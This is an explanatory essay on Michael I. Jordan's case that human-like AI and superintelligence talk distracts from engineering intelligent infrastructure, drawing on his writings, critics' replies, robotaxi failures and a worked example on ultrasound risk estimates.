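# Michael I. Jordan's case that talk of human-like AI distracts from engineering intelligent infrastructure

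## Michael Jordan's argument and its history

Michael I. Jordan is an American researcher in statistics, computer science and cognitive science who helped shape modern machine learning. For more than a decade he has told his own field that it is pursuing the wrong goal. He thinks the pressing job is to found a branch of engineering for the large systems of data and computation that already help decide who gets a loan or a diagnosis. Newspapers, investors and many researchers instead picture artificial intelligence as the making of a human-like mind, and lately of a mind far more capable than any person's. Jordan says talk of human-like machines draws people away from the engineering work.

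Jordan is 70, a professor emeritus at the University of California, Berkeley, and works full-time in Paris at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, where he heads a chair in "markets and learning", according to *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, Cerf's 2026 interview for the newspaper Libération. His reputation rests on technical work. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI's Knowledge Problem*, the notes to a November 2026 podcast, Schrepel highlights "mixtures of experts" (1991), a design that divides a task among several small learning programs and uses another component to choose between them, and latent Dirichlet allocation (2003), a method for finding themes across a collection of documents that are not stated in any single one. In 2016 the journal Science called him the most influential computer scientist in the world, and Dawson (2025), another podcast host, lists the IEEE John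 von Neumann Medal and the Allen Newell Award among his prizes.

Jordan knows how the systems work, but neither side's credentials settle who is right about where they lead. Geoffrey Hinton, one of his co-authors on the 1991 paper, has since won a Nobel Prize and become perhaps the best-known scientist to warn that AI could end humanity.

### The words in dispute

In *machine learning*, a programmer sets up a model with adjustable numbers instead of writing out the rules for a task. The computer measures the model's prediction errors on a set of examples and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to reduce them. A *large language model* (LLM) is trained this way to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of human text. Current chatbots and agents run on LLMs. Jordan (2025) insists in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* that the methods behind LLMs were ordinary machine learning and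 that the new ingredient was human language at massive scale.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means a machine that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. HEC Paris' *Are We All Wrong About AI?*, a business school's report on a conference where Jordan spoke, applies the term to systems that surpass people in every domain. Most writers would call that *superintelligence*, a machine that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. *Existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People often use the term to mean only extinction. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, the computer scientist Jerry Kaplan, who like Jordan traces the fear of AI to science fiction, told Mounk that it means "wiping out humanity".

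### From big data to superintelligence

Gomes (2014) interviewed Jordan for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data*, when "big data" and computer chips modelled on the brain were in fashion. Jordan's complaint about big data was statistical. In a table with a row for each person and a column for each fact about them, the number of ways to combine the columns grows exponentially with the number of columns. Thirty yes-or-no columns already give 2^30 combinations, about a billion. If the table covers a few thousand people, some combinations will seem linked to heart attacks purely by chance, and an analyst who searches long enough will find them.

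He compared the practice to building thousands of bridges without any science of bridges. Many would stand, some would fall, and nobody could tell beforehand which. He wanted every prediction to have error bars, a stated margin of error, and he expected a proper engineering approach to take decades. He also forecast a "big-data winter", a collapse of confidence and funding, within two to five years.

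Jordan publicly objected to how the magazine had presented him. Gomes replied in the comments under Bob (2014), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. He said that Jordan had checked and approved everything except the headline and the opening paragraph, and that Jordan had acknowledged, even in his protest, that the core of the piece was in his own words. It therefore seems fair to attribute the answers to Jordan and the word "delusions" in the headline to the editors.

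By 2018 Jordan was criticizing the term "AI" itself. That April he published the essay "Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet" on Medium, opening with a story about an ultrasound scan that a hospital had misread for statistical reasons. The Computing Community Consortium (2018), an American body for computing researchers, highlighted his warning that the public conversation could keep people from seeing most of what the field might do, and his wish for universities to bring social scientists into the work. The Harvard Data Science Review republished the essay in 2019 with eleven commentaries. Conversable Economist's *Is AI Just Recycled Intelligence, Which Needs Economics to Help It Along?* (2019) lists the commentators, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the statistician David Donoho and the finance scholar Andrew Lo.

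Jordan called his reply to them "Dr. AI or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Economics". He returned to economics a year later in *5 Q's for Dr. Michael I. Jordan*, telling Omaar (2020) that the latest wave of AI had focused too narrowly on systems that take in vast amounts of data, and that the field needed microeconomics and market design to give those data meaning. A second IEEE Spectrum interview, "Stop Calling Everything AI", followed in 2021. AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) introduces a recorded conversation between Jordan and Stephen José Hanson, who had written a rebuttal to the Medium essay.

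The same year, Jordan co-wrote *How AI Fails Us* with Divya Siddarth, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Glen Weyl, the political theorist Danielle Allen and others. *How AI Fails Us* objects to a vision of AI as large autonomous systems that outperform people in more and more fields. It argues that intelligence is social, not something a lone machine could have. It also makes a political charge absent from the 2014 interview, that this vision tends to concentrate power and decisions in an engineering elite. Jordan (2023) repeated the social point in slides for a signal-processing conference, where he called autonomy "a secondary goal at best".

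By February 2025, Jordan was attacking AGI by name. Opening a conference in Paris a few days before an international AI summit, he denounced what he called the "Silicon Valley Fever Dream" of collecting all human knowledge for free, spending trillions on one giant model and using it to save humanity. HEC Paris also reports his view that people would be having "a much more sober conversation" if the field had kept the name "machine learning".

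That last claim is hard to test, and Jordan's own history of the subject counts slightly against it. In *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, Jordan says that the phrase "AI" returned to prominence because LLMs produced fluent language and so seemed human-like. On that account, the label's revival followed from how the products behaved. A more sober name might have tempered the discussion somewhat, but people would still have been using machines that answered their questions in full sentences.

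Jordan posted that paper, the fullest version of his positive case, on 8 July 2025 and revised it in November. He proposes thinking of an LLM more as a culture than as a person, since anyone who uses one is dealing indirectly with the vast number of people whose writing went into it. He compares the wider systems developing around LLMs to a market. He points out that search engines had an unspoken bargain with writers, in which the engines used their pages for free and sent them visitors in return. An LLM gives the answer itself, so writers stop getting those visitors.

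Jordan also has a technical reason for turning to economics. Much of statistics deals with uncertainty that comes from seeing only a sample, and more data reduce it. But when a seller knows that a product is bad and has a motive to keep quiet, a situation economists call *information asymmetry*, a bigger sample tends not to solve the problem. Somebody has to design terms under which the seller does better by being honest. Jordan therefore wants engineers to combine computational, inferential and economic thinking when they design the algorithms, rather than leaving the social consequences for afterwards.

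In his May 2026 commencement speech at Berkeley, parts of which were translated into Bengali as *এআই–যুগে টিকে থাকতে কী করবেন, পড়ুন কম্পিউটারবিজ্ঞানীর পরামর্শ* (Jordan, 2026), Jordan told graduates that within a decade many jobs, including programming, will vanish or change in ways that are hard to foresee. He also said that inequality will widen in the early years, fake text and images will continue to disrupt society, and democracy will come under strain. He expects serious harm from AI, but through labour markets and bad information rather than machines pursuing their own goals.

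In October, after a summer of security incidents and public alarm, Jordan described to Libération how the vocabulary had inflated. "AI wasn't enough, so they started talking about AGI", he said, and now they were talking about superintelligence. In the 30 November podcast, he returned to the subject of error bars. According to Schrepel's summary, he said that language models sound equally certain whatever a user tells them, and that nobody tracks how old or how representative their data are. He also complained that the debate was split between people who want to build ever bigger and people who fear the machines will kill everyone.

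These statements are more consistent than their changing targets suggest. Jordan has been asking for error bars and comparing the field with older branches of engineering since 2014. He was also likening talk of the singularity, the idea of a runaway growth in machine intelligence, to science fiction twelve years ago. He told Gomes that he would be entertained by it, as he is by science fiction, but that it informed nothing he did academically. He now sees more harm in such talk. He told Cerf that it is fine behind the scenes but becomes "very, very harmful" to technology, young people and the outlook of whole countries once it is the dominant discourse.

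### The argument in five premises

Jordan makes his case in essays and interviews and has not, in any of these, set it out as a proof. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. The one word "AI" covers three different aims: imitating human minds (*human-imitative AI*), extending what people can do (*intelligence augmentation*), and building society-wide systems of data, computation and physical things (*intelligent infrastructure*).
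2. Imitating people is neither necessary nor sufficient for the other two. A search engine extends what people can know without resembling a person, and a convincing artificial person would not by itself give a city a working transport system.
3. Systems that already affect people's health, money and movements lack an engineering discipline of the kind that stands behind bridges or chemical plants.
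4. Superintelligence is science fiction.
5. Talk of superintelligence crowds out the missing engineering, by taking attention, talent and money that it needs.

Therefore research and policy should put the engineering first.

The premise about engineering has the longest history. In the 2025 paper, Jordan observes that electrical engineers had Maxwell's equations to guide them and built in modules, so they could trace a failure to one part and repair it. He says AI has nothing comparable and "we are winging it". He does not seem to think the remedy is to look inside the models. According to *Intelligence is collective, not artificial*, Web Directions' summary of an undated interview, he argues that engineers often don't need to know how a model works internally, provided its behaviour is predictable and they build other systems around it. His example is a loan application, where a separate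 program could explain a decision by finding the most similar cases.

When Cerf suggested that Jordan found the concept of superintelligence absurd, Jordan replied that it was "not absurd" but a science-fiction term. In Paris the year before, he had said that AI would not break the secret of human intelligence "for now". Both remarks leave open the possibility that somebody could build such a machine. Jordan most consistently defends the weaker claim that the idea has no engineering content today and gives a working researcher nothing to do. That could be true even if somebody builds such a machine in fifteen years.

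Jordan's claim that talk of human-like AI crowds out other work is a factual claim about where money, careers and legislation go. He has described several ways this might happen. In 2018 he worried about public attention, and in 2025 about the sums going into the largest models. Notes on VoiceRank for an undated podcast list a chapter on how science-fiction stories mislead young builders. But he mostly asserts this effect rather than documenting it, and the 2025 paper has no figures on funding, hiring or laws.

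Hardly anyone denies that this engineering is important. To conclude that it should come first, Jordan needs both of the last two premises, that the danger from superintelligence is remote and that talk of it competes with engineering for resources. If superintelligence is possible and fairly near, hospitals would still need error bars and everything Jordan says about engineering would stand, but work on the danger would also have a strong claim to priority, and "distraction" would be the wrong word for it. If superintelligence is a fantasy and talk of it takes no resources from the engineers, the talk is silly but harmless, which is roughly how Jordan treated it in 2014.

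### Whether he has given a probability

Many people in this debate estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Hinton, for example, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports. No published estimate from Jordan has come to light, and the 2025 paper contains none, though he may have given one elsewhere. When Gomes pressed him on the singularity, he answered that it was partly philosophy and partly literature. When Cerf asked about Hinton's warnings, Jordan said that none of the steps in Hinton's argument was credible.

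Jordan has been asking other people for error bars since 2014, but he has offered neither an estimate nor error bars for the probability of this danger. It would be a mistake to supply an estimate for him, because "science fiction" could mean that the chance is close to zero or that nobody has the means to estimate it. Those two readings have quite different consequences for policy. A government might reasonably ignore a danger that a careful statistician puts at one in a billion, but it would have less excuse for ignoring one that the statistician merely declines to put a number on.

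## Imitating people, helping people and building infrastructure

Jordan's 2018 essay sorts the work people call AI by its goal. One goal, which he calls *human-imitative AI*, is to build an entity that seems to be one of us, mentally if not physically. A program that could pass for a person in conversation on any subject would achieve much of this goal.

*Intelligence augmentation* (IA) uses computation and data to extend what people can know, say or create. Jordan counts a search engine as IA because it adds to a person's memory, and translation software because it lets people who share no language talk to each other. He also includes programs that generate sounds or images for an artist to work with. In the 2021 conversation on AIhub, he named Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, as the model for IA because Engelbart began with what people needed.

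*Intelligent infrastructure* (II) is a web of computation, data and physical things that supports human life at the scale of a society. Jordan's examples come from transport, medicine, commerce and finance. In the medical system he imagines, data would flow between doctors, laboratories and devices in and around patients' bodies, and doctors could apply what they learned from one group of patients to the care of another. He wants more than an "internet of things", which he takes to mean the more modest task of getting devices online.

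Jordan thinks the field took its name from John McCarthy and most of its methods from the tradition of Norbert Wiener. McCarthy, a mathematician then at Dartmouth College, coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 for a research programme closely tied to logic. Wiener, an older mathematician at MIT, already used the word "cybernetics" for his study of how machines and animals steer themselves by feedback, as a thermostat does when it measures the temperature and switches the heating on or off. Wiener drew on statistics, information theory and the mathematics of control. McCarthy later admitted that he had chosen a new term partly to distance himself from Wiener.

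Jordan gave Hanson an example from his own past. Backpropagation is the procedure that works out how much each adjustable number in a neural network contributed to an error, so that the training program can correct the number. David Rumelhart, the psychologist who helped popularize it in the 1980s, worked next door to Jordan, and Jordan noticed that control engineers had derived the same mathematics in the 1960s without any interest in brains. Hanson objected that Rumelhart had wanted to explain how minds process information and hadn't been thinking about control engineering.

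Both men can be right, but if they are, the history slightly weakens Jordan's case. The equations had been available to engineers for about twenty years, but people who wanted to model the mind did much of the work of bringing them into machine learning. Trying to imitate people has therefore led to useful tools, whether or not it is a good goal.

### One system under several headings

A single product can serve all three aims. For example, a doctor might ask a chatbot whether two drugs interact. The chatbot imitates people, because the company trained its model to continue text as a person would have written it. It also helps the doctor by extending her memory, as a search engine would. If a hospital group connects the chatbot to its records and a thousand doctors consult it every day, it becomes part of the infrastructure, and a single mistake about a drug can affect patients in every ward.

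The heading changes what should be measured. An examiner could judge imitation by whether the chatbot's answer reads like a physician's. To judge augmentation, a researcher would compare the decisions of doctors with and without the chatbot. Judging infrastructure is harder for the hospital group, because a thousand doctors relying on one program may all make the same mistake, whereas doctors working separately tend to make different ones.

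Whether a recommendation system counts as helping people or building infrastructure depends on what it recommends. A program that suggests songs augments each listener's knowledge of music, and a million people can take the same suggestion without interfering with each other. But a restaurant has limited space, perhaps forty tables, and in his reply to the commentators on the essay, which Conversable Economist reprints at length, Jordan pointed out that an app can send a crowd to the same restaurant. When a system recommends something scarce, its designer has to consider all the users together.

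A coding agent, a program that writes and tests software from instructions in ordinary language, counts as augmentation while a programmer directs it and checks the results. If she leaves it to work alone overnight, it looks more like an artificial programmer, even though the software is the same. If the code it writes goes into a payment network, the agent has also helped to build infrastructure.

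David Donoho would define augmentation more narrowly. In his comment on the essay, which Conversable Economist quotes, he described how a computer can record what people do when given a task and reuse those records to make new decisions. He called this "recycled" human intelligence and said it wasn't augmentation, because it doesn't expand what humans can do. His example was a spellchecker, which is as likely to introduce errors as to remove them when the writer already spells well.

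Jordan called Donoho's phrase "spot-on" as a description of learning from labelled examples, but their standards conflict somewhat. Translation software gives a person who speaks only French an ability that bilingual people already have. Jordan counts it as IA because it extends what the French speaker can do. Donoho presumably wouldn't, because it adds nothing to what humanity can do. Jordan's standard seems more useful here, since most of what people want from a tool is something that somebody else can already do.

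Not all machine learning recycles human decisions, either. Hanson said that Gerald Tesauro, an IBM researcher, trained a backgammon program on his own play. Hanson asked him what would happen when a better player came along. Tesauro later had two networks play each other for a month, and wrote to say that the program was now beating him and he didn't know how. Jordan made a similar exception for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which learned by trying vast numbers of moves in simulation.

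The three terms help an engineer decide what to test, but they are poor for sorting products or budgets. This makes it harder to support the later claim that one aim takes money from the others. If a company spends a billion dollars training a model that is used by doctors, programmers and people who want someone to chat to, nobody can say how much of that money went on imitation.

### Grosz and Lo on the human side

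Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist at Harvard, welcomed Jordan's call for an engineering discipline, but wrote in *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan’s article “Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn’t Happened Yet”* (Grosz, 2019) that he had left out an important historical lesson and a crucial dimension of the engineering challenge. The Harvard Data Science Review published her commentary as "The AI Revolution Needs Expertise in People, Publics, and Societies", which names the expertise she wanted engineers to bring in. Jordan had also asked for social scientists, so the two are close on that point.

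They disagree more about the history. Jordan thought she was revisiting what he called the "AI-versus-HCI wars". HCI, or human-computer interaction, is the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them. Grudin (2009), in *AI and HCI*, traces AI to mathematics and engineering and HCI to psychology. He thinks the two could have merged within half a century if other forces hadn't pushed them apart.

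People in those fields were arguing about augmentation long before Jordan. In the early 1960s the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel wrote that the decisive problem in machine translation was finding the best division of labour between people and computers. In 1997 Pattie Maes of MIT and the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman held a series of public debates, which Shneiderman recalls in *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Maes wanted software agents that would learn a user's interests and act on their own initiative, while Shneiderman wanted software that people could understand and control. Their arguments would apply with little change to the agents of 2026.

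Jordan answered Grosz by refusing to join either camp. He said neither had ever shown much interest in his home fields of statistics and optimization, and that people could call him "HCI" if they must. His answer doesn't rebut her historical point. Able people had spent decades on augmentation, and anyone founding a new discipline partly for that purpose should find out why that earlier work hadn't had more effect.

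*AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap* (2025) describes human-centered AI, the current name for the augmenting approach, as "missing", with little evidence that its principles had reached patents or the wider world. It proposes changing incentives within the HCI community so that researchers gain more from work that people end up using. The finding is about a set of academic principles, though, and augmentation itself has done extremely well. Search engines and spreadsheets are everywhere, and their builders didn't need such principles to make them.

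Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, puts more weight on what people imagine AI is for. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, he thinks people have paid too much attention to machines as substitutes for workers. He adds that automation and augmentation can both be profitable. If so, Jordan's vocabulary might help a little by pointing investors towards augmentation. But augmentation has had names and advocates since the 1960s, so a lack of words can't be the main obstacle.

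Andrew Lo, the finance scholar, wanted to bring human weakness into the model. By Jordan's account, Lo proposed to describe people computationally, lapses included, and then design software that would raise the quality of their decisions. He had a practical case in mind. Lo, in *Why robo-advisers need artificial stupidity*, argued that smarter algorithms can't yet stop people from making bad investment decisions. (A robo-adviser is an automated service that picks investments for its customers.)

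Jordan replied that this was intelligence augmentation under another description, and suggested calling it "stupidity mitigation". He granted that modelling people's errors was a reasonable scientific project, but doubted that it was the best way to avoid those errors.

Whether Jordan is right depends on who makes the final decision. The designers of a calculator don't need a theory of why people are bad at long division, because the calculator does the division itself. But if share prices fall by a fifth and a robo-adviser's calculations favour holding on, a frightened customer can still sell everything. To help him, the designers need some idea of how frightened customers behave, and may need to offer a portfolio that falls less sharply and that he will keep. Lo therefore seems to have the stronger argument about systems that advise people, because a partial imitation of a person, including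 the person's faults, can be a useful part of a tool that helps people.

### The artificial chemist

Jordan's second premise is that success in imitating people is neither sufficient nor necessary for the other two aims, and overlap between the three doesn't refute it. He argued against sufficiency with driverless cars. If engineers put a perfect copy of a competent human driver in every car, a city would still have traffic jams, because jams come from how the cars interact. In 2018 he expected the eventual transport system to resemble air traffic control more than the existing loosely coordinated human drivers, though with far more data and far finer decisions. He told Hanson that if each plane in a fleet decided for itself where to fly, the result would probably be chaos.

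This is also why he dislikes the word "autonomy" more than "intelligence". He wants systems that communicate and cooperate, and he thinks the ideal of a machine that does everything by itself leads people to believe that a handful of clever people can build it. He also worries about safety. When Hanson described robots that might look after the elderly, Jordan said he wasn't comfortable with autonomous robots that might go "haywire", a remark his critics could fairly cite against him.

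The 2018 essay argued from the history of engineering that building intelligent infrastructure doesn't require imitating humans first. Civil engineering didn't begin with an attempt to build an artificial bricklayer, and nobody who wanted chemical factories first created an artificial chemist to design them. Jordan told Hanson that people also didn't wait for a finished science of chemical plants before trying to build them. They sometimes failed, and the discipline grew out of what they learned.

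Brendan McCord, another commentator, asked what could guide researchers other than the brain, since it is hard to imagine any other intelligence. Jordan gave the example of a city's markets, which keep its restaurants supplied every day though nobody in them sees the whole system. He ranked studying the brain and trying to build human-imitative AI among the grandest challenges in science, and he wasn't telling anyone to stop, but he objected to treating them as the main goal of information technology in this era.

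People have founded several branches of engineering without artificial people, so artificial people weren't necessary for that. This history is weaker evidence about what to do now. Chemical engineers in 1900 had no artificial chemist to accept or reject, so their success can't show whether one would have helped them go faster.

### "Solve intelligence" and then the rest

Some heads of AI laboratories hold almost exactly the position that Jordan meant as a joke. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's laboratory DeepMind, has for years described its mission as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an audience in 2019 that his company had no plan for making money. He said it would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn a return for investors. When the audience laughed, Altman said he actually believed this.

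Jordan rejects the idea of building general intelligence first and then using it to design infrastructure. He told Hanson that DeepMind's version of this idea was "so wrong on so many levels". But its supporters have a serious argument. Engineers design power grids and chemical plants by reading, calculating, drafting and testing. If machines can do those things as well as a good engineer, a city could put ten thousand of them to work on its buses and traffic lights for less than it now pays a small team of consultants. The discipline that Jordan expects to take decades might then take a few years, and the machines could work on the error bars too. On this view, people who care about infrastructure have the most reason to want general intelligence built first.

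The argument also has an answer to the objection that cleverness is no substitute for data. In an essay reposted on the blog Brothers Judd, the writer estimates that biology sees perhaps one major discovery a year that gives scientists a new way to measure living things or intervene in them precisely, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in the field because they help scientists overcome its complexity and shortage of data. If intelligence produces such tools, more of it should eventually produce more data as well. The figures are one writer's rough guess, but the history of the microscope alone makes the general idea plausible.

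Both sides can cite protein folding in their favor. DeepMind built a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Jordan told Hanson that this was good science and a lasting contribution to human knowledge, though he thought DeepMind hadn't solved the whole problem. He refused to call it AI and described it as optimization and biological knowledge "brought together in a good engineering way".

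He has a point, since DeepMind's researchers built a specialised system for proteins and trained it on structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, without waiting for a general intelligence. Still, the company was pursuing general intelligence, which evidently didn't prevent this useful work and may have funded it.

By 2026 people were making claims for artificial engineers that would have sounded absurd when Jordan wrote his essay. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) discussed one such claim in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* and stressed the importance of independent evaluation. An operating system is the software that manages a computer's hardware and runs its other programs, and a commercial one takes large teams many years to build. A company that sells agents has an interest in such a story, so some suspicion is warranted. But even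 a much smaller achievement for that money would make the idea of an artificial chemist harder to dismiss.

Building an operating system is also about as favourable a test as an artificial engineer could have. Programmers have published complete designs for many operating systems, along with decades of textbooks, and an agent can run its code and find out within seconds whether it works. A city that redesigns its bus routes learns only after months whether the change was good, and the evidence may be that passengers have stopped riding. An agent that builds an operating system has done real engineering, but its success is weak evidence that it could do work like redesigning bus routes.

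### What a cleverer planner still wouldn't know

Jordan's best reply to the intelligence-first position is an old argument from economics, the *knowledge problem*. Friedrich Hayek gave the classic version in 1945, arguing that a central office could not run an economy because much of what it would need to know is scattered among millions of people, and some of it goes out of date within hours. On Schrepel's podcast, Jordan applied the argument to language models. He thinks a single model "sitting on a hill knowing everything" makes little sense, because people keep much of what they know local to protect their privacy or competitive advantage.

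Jordan gives the example of an app that recommends routes to the airport. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 3,000 people drive there each hour. The back road always takes 35 minutes. The motorway takes 20 minutes, plus another minute for every 100 cars on it. With 500 cars on the motorway, the trip takes 25 minutes, so the app gives good advice if it sends one more driver that way.

If all 3,000 drivers get the same advice and follow it, the trip takes 50 minutes. A better app would track the traffic and adjust its advice until both roads took the same time. That happens with 1,500 cars on the motorway, when everybody takes 35 minutes, the same as they would without the motorway. Total travel time is lowest with 750 cars on the motorway. Their drivers take 27.5 minutes, and the others still take 35.

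Any decent program can work out the number 750, but choosing which 750 people should go is much harder. One driver is about to miss a flight and another has two hours to spare, and neither has told the app. Jordan thinks the big technology companies are wrong to assume that the computer should work out what people want from their data. He argues that companies can't collect enough data to know such specific, changing wishes, and that nobody should want them to try. He would put a price, in some currency, on stretches of road and let drivers decide for themselves how urgent their trips are.

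*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* describes a price as a "lossy" summary, meaning that it throws away most of the detail but keeps something useful. A driver who pays three dollars for the motorway hasn't told anybody about her flight, her sick child or her job interview. Her payment shows only that the faster road was worth three dollars to her, which is enough for the traffic system to allocate the space.

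The price doesn't reflect some things that a city might care about. A rich man who is bored may outbid a poor woman who is late for work. Jordan accepts that markets need regulation, and his phrase "some currency" would allow a city to fix this by giving every resident the same number of travel points each month. But someone has to make the political decision between dollars and points.

A much more capable machine could get round some of these difficulties by gathering local data. In 2019 Jordan could reasonably say that no company would ever know whether a given driver was in a hurry. A person's assistant program may now have her permission to read her calendar, boarding pass and messages. A million such assistants, each acting for one person, could bid for road space without bothering anybody. That would remove much of the difficulty with knowledge that is local or short-lived.

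Knowledge is harder to obtain when people have reasons to conceal it. If an app asks drivers whether they are in a hurry and gives the fast road to those who say yes, nearly everyone will say yes. The app could check their calendars instead, but Jordan objects to that kind of prying. The same limit applies to new instruments that intelligence might invent. A better microscope will show the shape of a protein without anyone's consent, but a hospital can refuse to hand over its records, and a firm can refuse to tell a rival what it would pay.

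Jordan's own remedy, however, weakens the argument as a reply to Hassabis and Altman. A market designer can write rules that lead buyers to reveal enough of what they know through their choices, without knowing it herself. Writing such rules is intellectual work, which Jordan does himself. The knowledge problem doesn't prevent a machine from doing it too, by proposing rules, simulating them with thousands of artificial drivers and looking for ways participants could cheat.

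The knowledge problem rules out a single mind running the city from above, but not a machine designing good rules for a city where knowledge stays scattered. However intelligent that machine was, the city would still need infrastructure, including sensors, prices and ways to complain. Jordan's argument leaves open whether people or machines should design that infrastructure.

Even a capable designer would have to wait for some things. Real drivers may behave differently from simulated ones, so the city would need trials, as well as legal authority to charge for roads and the consent of the people who live there. London and New York both spent years arguing about congestion charges, and the mathematics wasn't the hardest part. These delays are a reason to expect the second of Hassabis's two steps to be slower than the first, and to start on it early.

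### Driverless cars without traffic control

Driverless cars are the best test of Jordan's 2018 argument because he chose the example himself. He expected a system like air traffic control but didn't say when it would arrive.

Robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, have since spread without any such system. In February 2026 Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Its cars share ordinary streets with human drivers, and each car uses its own sensors, maps and software to decide when to brake or change lanes. The company dispatches the fleet and employs people who can advise a car remotely, but no controller assigns a path to every vehicle in the city, as air traffic controllers do for aircraft.

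Jordan was wrong if he meant that driverless cars couldn't work at a useful scale until somebody had built a new coordinating system. His argument holds up better if he meant only that they need such a system, which can be an existing one. At every junction, Waymo's cars depend on traffic lights, lane markings and rules about who goes first. City engineers built that system over a century for human drivers, and Waymo uses it for free.

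Part of that system failed on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city and Waymo cars stopped in the road, some in the middle of junctions. The company later explained that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, as a human driver should, but sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation before they go. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many sent requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service.

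Another example with invented numbers shows how a sensible precaution could have this effect. If the staff can answer 100 requests a minute and normally receive 20, a car hardly waits at all. If a power cut pushes the rate to 150, the backlog grows by 50 every minute. After ten minutes 500 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will sit in the junction for five minutes. As with the airport app, the delay builds up without any single car making a bad decision, but here the scarce resource is the time of Waymo's staff rather than space on the motorway.

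Something similar had happened in August 2023, when about ten cars belonging to Cruise, a rival company that has since left the business, stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach district. Cruise said that crowds at a music festival had overloaded the mobile network it used to reach the cars. Human drivers make plenty of mistakes during power cuts and on festival nights, but they don't all depend on the same network to keep driving.

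One would expect failures like these from Jordan's argument, because they arose from connections between the cars and a shared resource, and a better artificial driver alone might not have prevented them. A much better driver would still have helped, because a car that never needed to send a request would never have joined the queue. Waymo's announced remedy was partly an improvement to the driver, since the company said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Waymo treated the event as a problem it could fix within its own fleet, without asking San Francisco for a new traffic system.

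While robotaxis are a small share of the traffic, human drivers can steer round a stalled one, and each company can manage its own cars. That may stop working as the fleets grow. If several companies supplied a third of the cars on a city's roads, their separate decisions could fill the same streets or block the same ambulance, and no single company could fix that. Somebody would then have to decide what the companies must tell one another and who gives way when the traffic lights fail. Jordan expected engineers to face such questions before driverless cars could spread, but cities now seem likely to face them afterwards.

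## How a medical inference fails when its data come from elsewhere

Jordan's 2018 essay opens with an ultrasound scan his wife had about fourteen years earlier, when she was pregnant. A geneticist pointed out some white spots around the heart of the fetus and told the couple that these were markers for Down syndrome and that their risk had gone up to 1 in 20. They could find out for certain through amniocentesis, in which a doctor draws fluid from around the fetus with a needle so that a laboratory can examine the chromosomes. But the procedure had roughly a 1 in 300 chance of killing the fetus.

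Jordan looked for the source of the 1 in 20 figure and traced the link between the spots and Down syndrome to a British study about ten years old. The hospital's scanner had a few hundred more pixels per square inch than the machine in that study, so he suspected that it was showing harmless specks the older one would have missed. When he told the geneticist, she said this explained why the hospital had started seeing more Down syndrome diagnoses when the new machine arrived. Jordan and his wife declined the amniocentesis, and she gave birth to a healthy girl.

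### The arithmetic of a sharper scanner

Some invented numbers show how much a new scanner could matter. Suppose that 1 fetus in 500 has Down syndrome, and that the old scanner shows white spots in 25 per cent of affected fetuses and 1 per cent of unaffected ones. The new scanner shows them in the same 25 per cent of affected fetuses but in 12.5 per cent of unaffected ones. For 100,000 pregnancies:

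| Illustrative figures | Old scanner | Sharper scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Affected fetuses with spots | 50 of 200 | 50 of 200 |
| Unaffected fetuses with spots | 998 of 99,800 | 12,475 of 99,800 |
| Risk of Down syndrome, given spots | 1 in 21 | 1 in 250 |
| Expected losses if every woman with this result has amniocentesis | 3.5 | 41.7 |
| Losses per case detected | 0.07 | 0.83 |

The geneticist would quote a risk about twelve times too high. The hospital would also lose about five fetuses for every six cases it found, compared with the one for every fourteen predicted from the old figures.

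Doctors summarize a sign like this with a *likelihood ratio*, its frequency in affected fetuses divided by its frequency in unaffected ones. Multiplying the odds before the scan by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. Here the ratio falls from 25 to 2. A sharper scanner might also show spots in more of the affected fetuses, but even if it showed them in every one, the risk would be only about 1 in 63, still below the old figure.

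### What the medical literature supports

The spots, called *echogenic intracardiac foci*, are small areas of the heart that reflect sound about as brightly as bone does. *Meta-analysis of second-trimester markers for trisomy 21* (Agathokleous, Chaveeva and colleagues, 2013) pooled 14 studies and found them in 24.4 per cent of fetuses with Down syndrome and 3.9 per cent of those with normal chromosomes. The likelihood ratio was about 5.8, which would raise a risk of 1 in 500 to about 1 in 87.

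For a woman in Jordan's wife's position, the relevant ratio is usually the one for spots with no other unusual signs on the scan. Agathokleous and colleagues put it at 0.95, which leaves the risk almost unchanged, because the absence of other signs is reassuring. Their calculation assumes that the signs occur independently of each other, but they knew of no systematic study that had tested this. *Diagnostic performance of intracardiac echogenic foci for Down syndrome*, by Sotiriadis, Makrydimas and Ioannidis, gives a higher ratio of 5.4 for spots on their own, and *Modernizing reporting and communication of isolated echogenic intracardiac foci*, by Oyelese, Wang and colleagues (2026), gives roughly 1.5 to 3. None of these ratios would raise a woman's risk from 1 in 500 to anywhere near 1 in 20.

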